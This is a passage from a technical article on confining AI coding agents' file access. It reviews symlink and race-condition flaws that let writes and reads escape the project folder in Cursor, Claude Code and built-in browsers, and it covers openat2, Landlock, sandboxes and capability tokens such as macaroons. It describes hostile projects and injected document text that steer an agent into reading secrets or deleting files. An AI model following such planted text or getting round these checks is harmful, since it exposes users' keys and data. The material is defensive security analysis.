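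The second flaw, CVE-2026-50548, was in how Cursor set the sandbox's boundary. The sandbox allowed a command to write in its working directory, which was normally the project folder. But the model could specify a different directory through an optional argument of the command tool, and Cursor then added that directory to the list of places where the command could write. Debian's *CVE-2026-50548* describes the same flaw and reports that version 3.0 fixed it. The operating system correctly enforced a list that the model could expand. An agent should be able to choose a working directory only from the folders it is already allowed to use.

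Wiz and Cato both cite CVE-2026-50549, the number Cursor issued for a fault that both companies had reported. Cato filed its report on 19 February 2026 and Wiz on 27 February, each describing a write that leaves the project through a link. The public record matches Cato's account more closely because it describes the failed resolution and a write without approval, whereas in Wiz's test the user saw the link's name in Cursor's view of the changes and clicked Accept.

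Neither company explains why the two reports share a number. Most likely, Cursor considered them one flaw with one fix. Wiz's test may have triggered the same fallback, because the login file it targeted doesn't exist on every computer. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June, the day Cursor assigned the number, but Cato says it was already in version 3.0, which Cursor released on 2 April. Cato also says Cursor confirmed this on 1 June.

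### Who is responsible for a trusted folder

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report on 15 February, a day after receiving it, as outside its threat model (the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand). Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts. In Wiz's scenario, the user had confirmed this and then approved the edit, so in Anthropic's view the decision was the user's.

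Wiz answers that approval requires accurate information. Someone who sees the name of a settings file can't meaningfully decide whether to allow a write to the login file. Wiz doesn't claim to have settled the question, but points out that Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it.

A good argument for Anthropic's position is that developers routinely run a project's tests and build scripts, which can already write wherever the developer can unless a sandbox confines them. A hostile link therefore adds little risk for a developer who meant to run the code anyway. It adds much more for someone who opened the folder so that the agent could help them judge whether the code was safe. The argument also doesn't explain why Claude Code asks about individual edits after the user has trusted the folder. Wiz is right that once Claude Code asks, the user's answer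 covers only what they saw.

When a link appears after the session has started, it is even harder to blame the user for trusting the folder. In Cato's attack, the folder could be harmless when the user opened it. Cursor at first rejected that report too, because its threat model excluded the misuse of MCP servers, but its security team reopened the case when Cato escalated it. Claude Code had a related flaw, CVE-2026-39861, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.64. According to *Claude Code* in the Nixpkgs security tracker, a command inside the sandbox could create a link to an outside location. Claude Code's own process, which ran outside the sandbox, would later write through that link without prompting the user, a write that neither the command nor the process could have made alone.

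The initial trust prompt gives users little information. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code's prompt used to warn about MCP servers that came with a project and let users continue without them. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general "Quick safety check" that doesn't mention these servers, although a project could still approve and start its own server once the user accepted.

Wiz and Anthropic also disagree about when Claude Code began to warn about links. On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic told Wiz that version 2.1.32 had added a link warning to the edit and write prompt on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the issue. Anthropic attributed the change to an internal review. But Wiz says it tested a later version, 2.1.42, and the prompt it reproduces has no warning. Perhaps the early warning covered only some links. Neither company has explained the discrepancy.

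### What Claude Code checks now

By late October 2026, Anthropic documented a stricter treatment of links. Users can write allow rules, which let a file tool run without a prompt, and deny rules, which block it. If *A* is the set of paths that an allow rule matches and *D* the set that a deny rule matches, then for a path that goes through a link:

- the allow rule applies only if *p* ∈ *A* and *r(p)* ∈ *A*;
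- the deny rule applies if *p* ∈ *D* or *r(p)* ∈ *D*.

A link can therefore remove access that its own path would have had, but it can't add any. Suppose a user allows reads in /work/reports and denies them in /work/keys. Request D2 is for /work/reports/latest.key, which is in *A*, but the link leads to /work/keys/signing.key, which is outside *A* and inside *D*. The allow rule doesn't apply and the deny rule does, so Claude Code refuses the read.

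Anthropic needed more than one attempt to make Claude Code's deny rules apply to files reached through links. OSV's *Claude Code* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.120 that let the agent open a denied file through a link. NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* describes the same failure in versions before 2.1.7.

Claude Code avoids the misleading prompt for writes by having its Edit and Write tools refuse any path that is itself a link and direct the model to the link's target. The model then has to make a new call that names the real file, so the check, the prompt and the write all concern the same path. A write can still reach a file through a linked folder. If that file is outside the working folders, Claude Code doesn't approve the write automatically in the mode that accepts edits, and the prompt names the resolved path. When Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, it refuses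 the operation, whereas Cursor used to fall back.

When the file tools open a file, they also confirm that the path still leads to the approved location. This is meant to counter the check-to-use race. CodeAnt AI's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* reported a form of this race in Claude Code on macOS.

An accurate approval prompt helps only if the user reads it. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that stops the editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode, even if the user approves the write. The setting doesn't cover scripts that the agent runs, which still need a sandbox.

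### Files that no tool call asks for

All these repairs apply when the agent calls a tool. Claude Code also reads some files automatically, before the model does anything. At the start of a session, it loads CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that can come with a project and can import other files by path.

In July 2026, the security company Tego AI (2026) reported that an import could name a link inside the project that led to a file elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code followed the link and put the file's contents into its first request to the model. Claude Code had a dialog to catch imports from outside the project, but the dialog didn't appear because Claude Code checked the link's name, which was inside the project. The permission rules for file tools had no effect either, because the model had not called a tool.

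By then, Anthropic had twice fixed how the permission system handles links, but neither fix covered the code that loads instructions. A control on one way of accessing a file can miss another, as the University of Vermont guide warns about file tools and shell commands. Capability tokens have the same limit, because reads outside a tool call happen without one.

Normally the file's contents go to the company that runs the model, and the project's author receives nothing. To receive them, the author would also have to redirect Claude Code's requests to another computer, which a settings file in the project could do through a behaviour that was already known. Tego AI's headline about the link sending files to attackers leaves out this step. The author would also have to guess the path of a file that the developer's account can read. This is easiest on automated build machines and in standard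 containers, where sensitive files tend to be in predictable places.

Anthropic closed this report too, saying that accepting the trust prompt already gives a project broad access to read, edit and run files. Tego AI accepts that Anthropic applied its threat model consistently but objects to the model itself. Its head of research, Tomer Niv, argues that a single click can't distinguish permission to run a project's code from permission to read a private key and send it away. Niv adds that users may never see the prompt for a particular project, because trust in a parent folder carries over to its subfolders. Since 22 July, two days before Tego AI published, Claude Code's trust prompts have named the top folder that the permission covers, which helps only when the prompt appears.

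By late November, Anthropic was describing an import as external if its path resolves outside the working folder, and said Claude Code lists such files for approval before loading them. Claude Code treats links in a project's rules folder the same way. If the program follows links when it resolves an import, the approval step closes the route Tego AI found. Anthropic's description gives no date for the change.

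Built-in browsers are another way around the file tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Forever Security tested the browsers coding assistants use to preview pages. When a developer clicked on a page in a hostile project, it opened in the assistant's own browser. Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code limited the page to its project folder but not the background scripts it started, which could read any file on the computer. OpenAI's Codex had no folder limit.

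Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports, again because the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable in a folder it doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

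## Linux openat2 and checking a path while opening the file

Request E still gets past the rewritten Filesystem server when a tool reads a file, because the kernel looks up the path again after the server has approved it. Linux 5.6, released in 2020, added a system call named openat2 that makes the check part of the lookup.

### Why a better check of the path can't close the gap

In request E, another process replaces /work/reports/draft.txt with a link to /work/keys/signing.key after the gate has approved the path and before the tool opens it. Replacing a folder also works, as in variant E2, where the request is for /work/reports/drafts/plan.txt and the other process replaces the folder "drafts" with a link of the same name. The Unix option O_NOFOLLOW blocks opening a link only when the link is the last component of the path, so it would stop E but not E2.

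The location *r*(*p*) that a path *p* reaches can change, so let *r*₁(*p*) be the location when the gate checks the path and *r*₂(*p*) the location when the tool opens the file. The gate tests whether *r*₁(*p*) is inside the folder, but the user needs *r*₂(*p*) to be inside it. Even a gate that examined every byte on the disk during its check could not detect a swap made afterwards.

Checking again just before opening makes the gap shorter, but the other process can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A program can also open the file first and then check which file the kernel opened. That works for reading but can be too late for writing, because opening a file may create it or erase its contents.

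The other process can belong to the same user as the agent. For example, an agent may start a project's build script in the background and use its file tools in the same folder while the script runs. If a stranger wrote the project, the script can make the swap.

### Opening a file from a folder handle

A program that uses openat2 first opens the allowed folder, here /work/reports, and keeps its handle, a number that identifies an open file or folder (a file descriptor in Unix). The handle refers to the folder itself, not its name, so it still refers to the same folder if someone renames that folder or puts something else at /work/reports.

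The call takes that handle, a path, a set of options and the size of the option structure. *openat2(2)*, the Linux manual page, describes three option fields. One specifies how to open the file, such as for reading or writing, and another sets the permission bits of a new file. The third, "resolve", restricts the path lookup.

For request A, the program passes openat2 its handle on /work/reports, the relative path "march.txt" and the option RESOLVE_BENEATH. The kernel starts at the folder and looks up one component at a time. If a step would leave the folder, through "..", a link or an absolute path, the call fails with EXDEV. Otherwise the kernel returns a handle on the open file. The tool reads through this handle, so it doesn't have to look up the path again.

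With request E, the result now depends on when the swap happens. If the link is already there when the kernel reaches "draft.txt", the kernel finds that it leads outside and returns EXDEV. If the kernel gets there first, it opens the ordinary file, and a later swap doesn't affect the handle. Neither case opens the signing key, and the same reasoning applies to E2.

Folders can move while the kernel is looking up a path. Suppose a path goes down through several folders and then back up with "..". If another process moves the deepest folder closer to the top while the kernel is in it, the remaining ".." components start from a higher place and could lead out of the allowed folder. Neil also describes this race. When the kernel can't confirm that a ".." stayed inside the allowed folder, openat2 returns the error EAGAIN, and the caller may try again.

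A harmless rename can cause EAGAIN, so a few retries are reasonable, but after that the program should refuse the request. Falling back to an ordinary open would repeat the mistake in the old Filesystem server and in Cursor, which both fell back to a weaker check when the first one failed.

### The resolve options and the six requests

RESOLVE_BENEATH refuses some harmless links. If /work/reports/current links to the absolute path /work/reports/2026, the call fails even though the target is inside the folder. The call works if the link uses the relative path "2026" instead.

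RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treats the allowed folder as "/" for a single call, whereas the older chroot call makes a lasting change to the root directory of the whole process. Absolute paths and absolute links start from the folder, and ".." at the top stays at the top. This is useful for an unpacked container image, whose links are written as if the image were the whole disk. The drawback in a gate is that a request for a file outside the folder may open a different file inside it. For example, Request B is for ../payroll.txt, so a write could create a new payroll.txt in /work/reports and return success.

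With RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, openat2 fails with the error ELOOP if the path contains a symbolic link. The flag doesn't restrict ".." or absolute paths, so a gate should combine it with RESOLVE_BENEATH. The manual page recommends letting users turn the flag off unless the program needs it for a specific security purpose, because symbolic links are common and a system update can replace an ordinary folder with one.

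RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS blocks magic links, which are mostly found in /proc, where Linux shows its running processes. A magic link can take the kernel straight to an object, such as a file that another process has open. A link followed inside a container may lead outside it. RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT also block magic links at present, but according to the manual page this may change, so programs should set RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly.

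The table assumes the program first rewrites each path relative to /work/reports, so request C becomes ../reports-old/march.txt. "Not found" means the kernel looked inside the allowed folder and did not find the file.

| Request | RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a file in the folder | opens | opens | opens |
| B: climbs out with ".." | EXDEV | not found | opens the payroll file |
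| C: sibling folder | EXDEV | not found | opens the file in the sibling folder |
| D: link to /work/keys | EXDEV | not found | ELOOP |
| E: target swapped during the request | original file or EXDEV | original file or not found | original file or ELOOP |
| F: allowed file, unwanted action | opens | opens | opens |

Errors in the rewriting step do less damage than the prefix flaw did in the Filesystem server. A program with a bug in this step might cut "/work/reports" off the front of request C and pass "-old/march.txt" to the kernel. The kernel would look up that path inside the allowed folder and find no such file.

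In the table, the agent is assumed to overwrite april.txt in request F, because openat2 can open and create files but not delete them. The Linux call for deletion, unlinkat, accepts a folder handle but has none of openat2's resolve options. A program can get the same protection by opening the parent folder with openat2 and then deleting a single name through that handle. If someone has swapped the file for a link, unlinkat deletes the link, not its target.

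The program that opens the file has to make the openat2 call. A gate in the client can't do this for a separate tool server, so it can only check a path that the server will look up later.

Unlike the older openat call, which ignores options it doesn't recognize, openat2 returns an error, so a program can detect when an old kernel doesn't support a restriction. As of the February 2026 manual page, the GNU C library had no function for openat2, so programs had to use the generic system call interface or another library. For example, the Go library *filepath-securejoin* uses openat2 on Linux 5.6 or later.

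### Folder handles as capabilities

Each of Hardy's capabilities identified a file and authorized the holder to use it. A folder handle can do the same for everything beneath a folder, but on ordinary Unix it doesn't confine the process that holds it. By default openat accepts absolute paths, ".." and links that lead outside the folder, according to Go's proposal for a safer interface. RESOLVE_BENEATH confines a single openat2 call to the folder. The process still has its ambient authority, so code that calls plain "open" can reach any file the user can.

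Capsicum, a part of FreeBSD, removes that authority. A process opens the files and folders it needs and then enters capability mode, which it can't leave. From then on, the kernel refuses absolute paths, and the process can open files only through folder handles it already holds or receives from another process. It can also restrict a handle, for example to reading only. If Tymshare's compiler had run this way, it would have had the two separate capabilities Hardy wanted for it.

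FreeBSD also had an option for single calls, O_BENEATH, before Linux had openat2. According to the Linux manual page, a well-known bug made O_BENEATH effectively insecure. The Linux developers copied the idea without the bug, and FreeBSD 13 then replaced O_BENEATH with an option based on the Linux version.

WASI, a system interface for programs compiled to WebAssembly, applies from the start the kind of restrictions that a Capsicum program takes on later. The program that runs a WebAssembly module opens certain directories in advance and gives the module handles to them. The module can open files only relative to one of these preopened directories. This protection depends on the software that runs the module, and Neil notes that not all WASI implementations fully support it.

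Go 1.24, released in 2025, added os.Root. A program opens a folder as a Root and then opens, creates, inspects or removes files through it. Symbolic links work if they are relative and stay inside the folder. Neil suggests that code which joins a fixed folder to a filename from elsewhere should probably use os.Root instead. The original version walked the path itself with the openat family of calls rather than using openat2. This is slower for long paths but works on other Unix systems.

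A process can pass an open handle to another process on the same machine, but it can't send one in an MCP message, because the handle's number has no meaning in another kernel. An MCP message can carry a capability token instead. The server can check the token, pick the handle for the folder in the token's scope, and open the requested file through that handle.

### Two escapes from os.Root

os.Root has itself had flaws that let a program out of the folder. On 7 July 2026, Go (2026) announced a fix for CVE-2026-39822, which Mundur had reported. When a path ended in a slash and its last component was a link, os.Root on Unix followed the link even if it led outside.

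The cause was a wrong assumption that O_NOFOLLOW, which os.Root used when opening path components, would stop the kernel from following a link at the end of the path. If the path ends in a slash, the kernel treats it as a request for a folder and follows the link anyway. This limited the damage, because a program could directly open only an outside folder this way, not a file. But according to Go's description of the fix, an attacker might sometimes be able to move an outside folder into the allowed one and then read the files in it.

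os.Root now removes trailing slashes at the start, remembers separately that they were there, and never puts them back. It resolves the last link in its own code and checks that the result is a folder. The developers also added tests that run many combinations of files, folders, links and slashes, once through os.Root and once without it, and compare the results. Versions 1.26.5 and 1.25.12 contain the fix, and Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists all earlier releases in both series as affected.

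An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-27139, was a check-to-use race. When a program opened a folder through os.Root and listed its contents, Go looked up each file's details by its full path. If another process replaced the folder with a link after the listing but before the lookup, Go could return details of a file somewhere else (Go, 2026). According to a notice on the oss-sec mailing list, the flaw exposed only metadata, such as whether a file exists and how large it is. The repaired code looks up each file relative to the folder handle.

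In both cases, code outside the kernel reproduced the kernel's path lookup and got a detail wrong. With openat2, only the kernel does the lookup, which is a reason to prefer it where it is available.

### Landlock and rules for a whole process

openat2 protects only the calls that use it. If an agent runs a shell command, that command opens files by itself, and neither the gate nor the tool server sees the paths. Limiting it takes a rule for the whole process.

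Landlock, in Linux since version 5.13, lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for programmers, sets out the steps:

1. The process lists the actions it wants to control, such as reading, writing and deleting files. Landlock will deny these unless a rule allows them.
2. It opens each allowed folder and adds a rule that attaches the permitted actions to that handle.
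3. It applies the rules to itself. The kernel enforces them on the process and on every process it starts afterwards.

Once a process applies Landlock rules, nobody can remove them. The process can add more layers of rules, up to 16 in total, but every layer must allow an action, so the process's access can only shrink. Landlock checks its rules against the file the kernel actually reaches, so it blocks requests B to E whether they come from shell commands or tools.

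Landlock rules apply to a whole process, so they are a poor match for tokens that change from call to call. If one server handles two tokens, each for a different folder, its Landlock rules must allow both folders, and it needs openat2 to keep each call inside the right one. The server could also start a separate process for each token.

Landlock has gaps that matter for an agent. File handles the process opened before applying the rules keep working. Landlock also can't yet restrict some actions, including reading a file's details and changing its permissions, so a confined command may still be able to change the permissions of a file it can't open. Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever the kernel offers, and the sample code keeps running unprotected if Landlock is missing. That is sensible for a program that uses Landlock as extra protection,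 but a gate that relies on Landlock alone to control shell commands should refuse to start without it.

Salaün also warns about confused deputies. Some programs run with more privilege than the user who starts them. If a confined process could start one, the program would run with its extra privilege under unexpected restrictions, and someone might be able to exploit that. Ordinary processes must therefore give up the ability to gain privileges before they can use Landlock.

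### Which coding agents use operating-system rules

*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes Cursor's Linux sandbox, which combines Landlock with seccomp, which blocks unsafe system calls. Seccomp alone wasn't enough because it has no easy access to the path of the file being opened. Cursor also covers files that the user has told it to ignore with copies that sandboxed processes can't read or change. Finding those files is the slowest part. On Windows, Cursor runs the same sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's environment for Linux programs. In February 2026, a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox, and sandboxed agents stopped to ask for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

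On Linux, Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap, which starts a command with its own view of the file system, where folders can be missing or read-only. On macOS, all three agents use Seatbelt, which applies a list of permitted actions to a command and everything it starts. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Haugland found the alternatives worse. Virtual machines, for example, started too slowly and used too much memory.

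OpenAI's *Sandbox*, in a copy from June 2026, says that Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode and applies it to both commands and built-in file operations. OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex because Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default. On native Windows, commands run without a sandbox. On other systems, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to exit instead. The model can request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and depending on the settings, the user may not see a prompt. The built-in file tools and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, and the MCP servers keep the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a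 container or through a separate package that applies the same sandbox.

### Hard links, mounted folders and other limits

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it contains no path, so the kernel has nothing to follow. If /work/reports/notes.txt is a hard link to the signing key, every component of that path is inside the folder and openat2 opens the key. A program can check how many names an open file has, but the count doesn't show where the other names are, and some package managers routinely create hard links.

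Landlock is better suited to blocking new hard links. A confined process can't link or move a file to a different folder unless a rule allows it, and even with such a rule, the link or move can't make the file more accessible. Existing hard links in an allowed folder still work, because Landlock's rules depend on the folder through which the process reaches the file.

Administrators can also make a folder appear in a second place by using a bind mount. If /work/keys is mounted inside /work/reports, RESOLVE_BENEATH lets the agent in. Another option, RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, blocks access to mounted folders, but many systems use such mounts for ordinary purposes. Both options return EXDEV, so a program that sets both can't tell from the error which one stopped the request. os.Root doesn't block bind mounts or, according to Go's documentation, device files. Neil defends allowing bind mounts by arguing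 that ordinary users can't create them, although they can create symbolic links.

Some platforms lack the necessary calls. The file functions in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, can't open a file relative to a folder handle. When a Go program runs on Node.js, os.Root has only the folder's name, so the race is possible again. Anthropic's Filesystem server is a Node.js program, so its developers can't close the gap for request E with the built-in functions alone. On Windows, os.Root keeps a handle open, which prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the folder. os.Root also refuses Windows device names such as NUL.

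None of these mechanisms helps with request F, because the agent is allowed to change april.txt. A permitted write can also do harm later if a trusted program outside the sandbox runs the file or loads settings from it.

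## Macaroons and permissions that can only be narrowed

A capability token can specify which folder each call to a server using openat2 may touch. Agents often pass part of a job to other agents, so they may have to pass on a token too. If an agent shares its own token, the helper can do everything the agent can, but requesting a narrower token each time involves the issuer in every handover.

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They designed it for web services, as an improvement on cookies. A macaroon contains one HMAC tag and a list of caveats, which are conditions that must hold for the server to accept it. Any holder can add a caveat, but removing one requires an earlier tag or the issuer's secret key. Narrowing a token's permissions is called attenuation.

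### The chain of tags

The issuer has a secret root key *K* and gives each macaroon a public identifier *n*, such as a random number, which it can later use to find *K*. If the caveats are *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, the tags are:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, *c*₂)

and so on up to *t*ₘ. Each tag serves as the key for the next one. The macaroon contains *n*, the caveats and only the last tag.

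Suppose an issuer lets an agent read files. The issuer writes the caveat "tool = read_file", computes *t*₀ and *t*₁, and gives the agent a macaroon with *t*₁. To have a helper summarize some reports, the agent adds "path in /work/reports", computes *t*₂ from *t*₁, and sends the helper the new macaroon. Just before making a call, the helper adds "time before 14:05" and computes *t*₃ from *t*₂.

| Who has the token | Caveats | Tag in the token | Tags they can't work out |
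|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | tool = read_file | *t*₁ | *t*₀ |
| Helper | the same, and path in /work/reports | *t*₂ | *t*₀, *t*₁ |
| Someone who copies the helper's call | the same, and time before 14:05 | *t*₃ | *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ |

At 14:03 the helper sends request A, for /work/reports/march.txt. The server checks the macaroon as follows:

1. It uses *n* to find *K*.
2. It recomputes *t*₀ to *t*₃ from *K*, *n* and the caveats it received.
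3. It compares its own *t*₃ with the tag in the macaroon.
4. It tests every caveat against the call, using its own clock for the time limit.

The server allows the call only if the tags match and every caveat holds. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, a caveat that the server can't confirm counts as false, so the server rejects a call with a caveat it can't interpret instead of ignoring the limit.

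Someone who copied the call and wanted to repeat it at 15:00 would have to remove the time limit, and a macaroon without that caveat needs the tag *t*₂. The copy contains only *t*₃, which the helper computed with *t*₂ as the key, and an HMAC doesn't reveal its key. Changing "/work/reports" to "/work" would require *t*₁. Adding "path in /work" at the end would work but achieve nothing, because the server would still test the older caveat. If *S*(*c*) is the set of calls that satisfy caveat *c*, a macaroon permits

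*S*(*c*₁) ∩ *S*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*c*ₘ),

and intersecting this with another set can't add a call.

Narrowing a token limits only the people and programs that receive the narrower copy. The main agent still has *t*₁ and can read files outside /work/reports, so the caveat it wrote for its helper gives no protection if a document steers the main agent. Software that runs an agent should therefore keep the wider token where the model can't use it while the model reads untrusted text.

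A macaroon also permits whatever its caveats don't exclude. If an issuer limits a token to a folder but not to particular tools, and the server's developers later add a tool for deleting files, the old token would also permit deletion in that folder. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the server refuse a new operation like this unless a newer token explicitly allows it.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to pass permissions between AI agents and avoids the problem by requiring lists of what is allowed. Every agent must restate the permissions it passes on, and the final call must be on every list. If an agent omits its list, the call is refused.

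Someone or something still has to choose the limits, and CAPMAS uses a model to do this before any agent starts. The model matches the user's request to a small set of permissions. In tests with more than 3,100 possible operations, the set contained everything the request needed in about 91% of cases. CAPMAS also granted 99.5% fewer unnecessary permissions than a system that passes on all of the user's permissions. These were operations on web services, and choosing the right folder for a task may be easier or harder.

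### Caveats that another service must confirm

Birgisson and colleagues consider third-party caveats their main innovation. Such a caveat makes a macaroon usable only if some other service confirms a condition. For example, a token for deleting files might require the user's approval, which a separate approval service collects. If the macaroon's current tag is *t*, the agent's software adds the caveat like this:

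1. It picks a new random key *k*.
2. It encrypts *k* and the condition so that only the approval service can read them.
3. It encrypts *k* again, with *t* as the key.
4. It puts both encrypted texts in the caveat and computes the next tag.

The approval service decrypts its copy and asks the user. If the user agrees, the service issues a second macaroon with *k* as the root key, and the agent sends both macaroons with the call. The file server recomputes the chain as far as *t*, uses *t* to recover *k*, and checks the second macaroon. The file server doesn't need any arrangement with the approval service.

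The approval service can add caveats, such as a single file and a one-minute limit. This could stop request F, in which text in a draft steers the agent into deleting april.txt, because the user would see the file's name and could refuse. If the prompt named a link instead of the file it points to, the user wouldn't know which file they were approving, as happened in several coding assistants.

A dishonest server that received an approval might try to use it with a different macaroon. To prevent this, the agent's software ties the approval to the main macaroon before sending both, for instance by hashing their tags together.

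### What the security argument rests on

The security argument requires a secret, hard-to-guess root key and a sound HMAC. Sound means that nobody can compute a tag without the key and that tags look random enough to serve as keys. Given both, someone without the root key can produce a valid macaroon only by adding caveats to one they have. López-Alt (2013) defined macaroon security formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. According to Birgisson and colleagues, she proved three constructions secure and found that the encryption in third-party caveats must also detect tampering.

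The proof concerns exact strings of bytes, so the issuer and the server must interpret them the same way. Each caveat has its own step in the chain, so one can't run into the next, but fields inside a caveat can still be confused. CAPMAS separates them with a vertical bar, as in "permit:read|aud:Agent_1". A gate that used this format for paths would need to escape the bar, because Linux allows it in file names and part of a name could otherwise be read as another field.

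Even with a perfect proof, a stolen macaroon works for whoever has it. Niyikiza (*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, 2026) points out that agents' tokens pass through the model's context, tool results and messages to other agents, where other components can see them. Birgisson and colleagues suggest caveats that limit a token to one network address or a few seconds. Restricting the address does little to protect a local file server, because the thief's program may run on the same computer. A short time limit, such as the helper's, works better.

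Every server that can check a macaroon can also issue one, because it needs *K* to recompute the tags, and anyone with *K* can make a macaroon with any caveats or none. If ten file servers share a key, a break-in at one exposes all ten. To avoid this, each server can have its own key, or a central service can do the checking. CAPMAS uses a central service. Agents can narrow tokens without contacting any service, but the server they call must send each token there to be checked before it acts.

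To cancel a macaroon early, the server must store some data. It can keep a list of cancelled identifiers or, if it stores a separate root key for each macaroon, delete that key. Either method also cancels every narrowed copy, because the copies have the same identifier. The server must also store a count to limit the number of uses, because using a macaroon doesn't change it.

### A genuine token and request D

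Suppose the helper uses its token for request D, in which the folder "archive" is a link to /work/keys. The tag is correct, the tool is read_file and the time is 14:03. The remaining caveat is "path in /work/reports", and whether it holds depends on how the server tests the path.

A server that checks only the text of the path sends back the signing key. The HMAC proves that the caveat "path in /work/reports" is genuine, but it doesn't define "in". Birgisson and colleagues leave each service to define what caveats mean. A file server should therefore enforce this caveat with openat2, starting from a handle on /work/reports, which also deals with the race in request E.

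### Biscuit and public-key signatures

With public-key signatures, the issuer signs tokens with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify them but can't issue new ones.

Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) introduced a token that uses public-key signatures and can be narrowed like a macaroon. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. According to Biscuit's library documentation, each signature covers a block's contents and the public key for the next block. To add a block, the holder signs it with the private key that matches the last public key in the token, and includes a new public key for the block after it.

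Under Biscuit's specification, the holder should then destroy the private key it used. That key has the same role as an earlier tag in a macaroon. Later holders don't have it, so they can't remove the last block and sign a looser one. A holder can also seal a token to prevent anyone from narrowing it further.

Clever Cloud also wanted to replace free-form caveats, because every developer had to invent a way to write and test them. Biscuit instead has a logic language based on Datalog, in which issuers and holders write checks that must all pass. A check on the text of a path would still accept request D.

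Signatures are slower than HMACs, though this matters less for agents than for web services. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 microseconds for an RSA signature. Veski and colleagues compared macaroons with nested tokens signed by agents. With ten caveats, a macaroon took 0.04 milliseconds to check and a signed token took 2.54 milliseconds. The signed tokens also grew past 500 megabytes before they reached 100 caveats, but only because the prototype re-encoded the whole token at each step. Biscuit adds blocks to a list, so the size result doesn't apply to it.

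In ten complete runs of CAPMAS, a request took 10.8 seconds on average, and the language model accounted for about 10 of them. A few milliseconds for signatures would make no noticeable difference. The better reason to choose HMAC is that the issuer and the gate can be the same program on one computer, so the key doesn't have to be shared with another server.

### Tokens that require proof of possession

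Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens are designed for agents and build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to online accounts. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has written an implementation. In October 2026, the draft was still an individual submission without IETF endorsement. The latest version at that time, dated 15 June, expires on 17 December 2026 unless replaced.

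Each token lists the tools its holder may call, constraints on their arguments, an expiry time and the holder's public key. To narrow a token for a helper, an agent writes a new one that contains the helper's public key and a hash of the agent's own token, then signs the new token with its private key. The helper sends the gate the whole chain of tokens, and the gate needs only the original issuer's public key to check it.

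For each call, the helper must also prove that it has the private key matching the last token, which is called proof of possession. The helper signs a short message containing the token's identifier, the tool's name, the exact arguments and the current time. The gate verifies the signature, compares the arguments with those in the actual call, and rejects the message if its timestamp is more than about 30 seconds from the gate's own clock. Someone who stole only the tokens could not produce a valid signature.

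A thief who also copied the message could repeat the same call for up to a minute. That does little harm when the call only reads a file. For operations that change or delete data, the draft requires the gate to keep a record of the messages it has accepted, so even this design needs some stored state. The message can also name the server it is for. If it doesn't, another server that accepts the same tokens might accept the copy.

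Proof of possession doesn't stop request F, and Niyikiza lists unwanted actions within a token's limits among the threats that the draft doesn't address.

When Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden asked why it didn't use macaroons. Madden (2024) had given reasons against them in a talk, including the lack of a standard and a "quirky" main library. Niyikiza answered that the draft's tokens are meant to cross between organizations, where a gate shouldn't need to share a secret with the issuer. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September Internet-Draft meant to converge with Niyikiza's, also objects to macaroons because every verifier holds the key used to issue them.

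Madden noticed that the draft gives up one of the macaroon's protections. A narrowed macaroon no longer contains the earlier tag, but in the draft the wider tokens stay valid and are sent with the narrower one. Niyikiza agreed, and said that a helper can't use a wider token because it doesn't have that token's private key. This depends on keeping the keys apart. On a developer's computer, several agents may run under the same user account, and the kernel would normally let each of them read the others' key files.

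### When one constraint is narrower than another

A server that checks a macaroon tests every caveat, so it doesn't need to check whether one is narrower than another. The gate in Niyikiza's draft tests the call against only the constraints in the last token, so it must first confirm that each token permits no more than its parent.

A child constraint *c* is at least as narrow as a parent constraint *d* if every value that satisfies *c* also satisfies *d*. A gate can't try every possible value, so the draft gives a rule for each permitted pair of constraint types. The gate must refuse any pair without a rule. Here are some results for a path argument, with the file names shortened:

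| Parent permits | Child permits | Is the child narrower? | Does the gate accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
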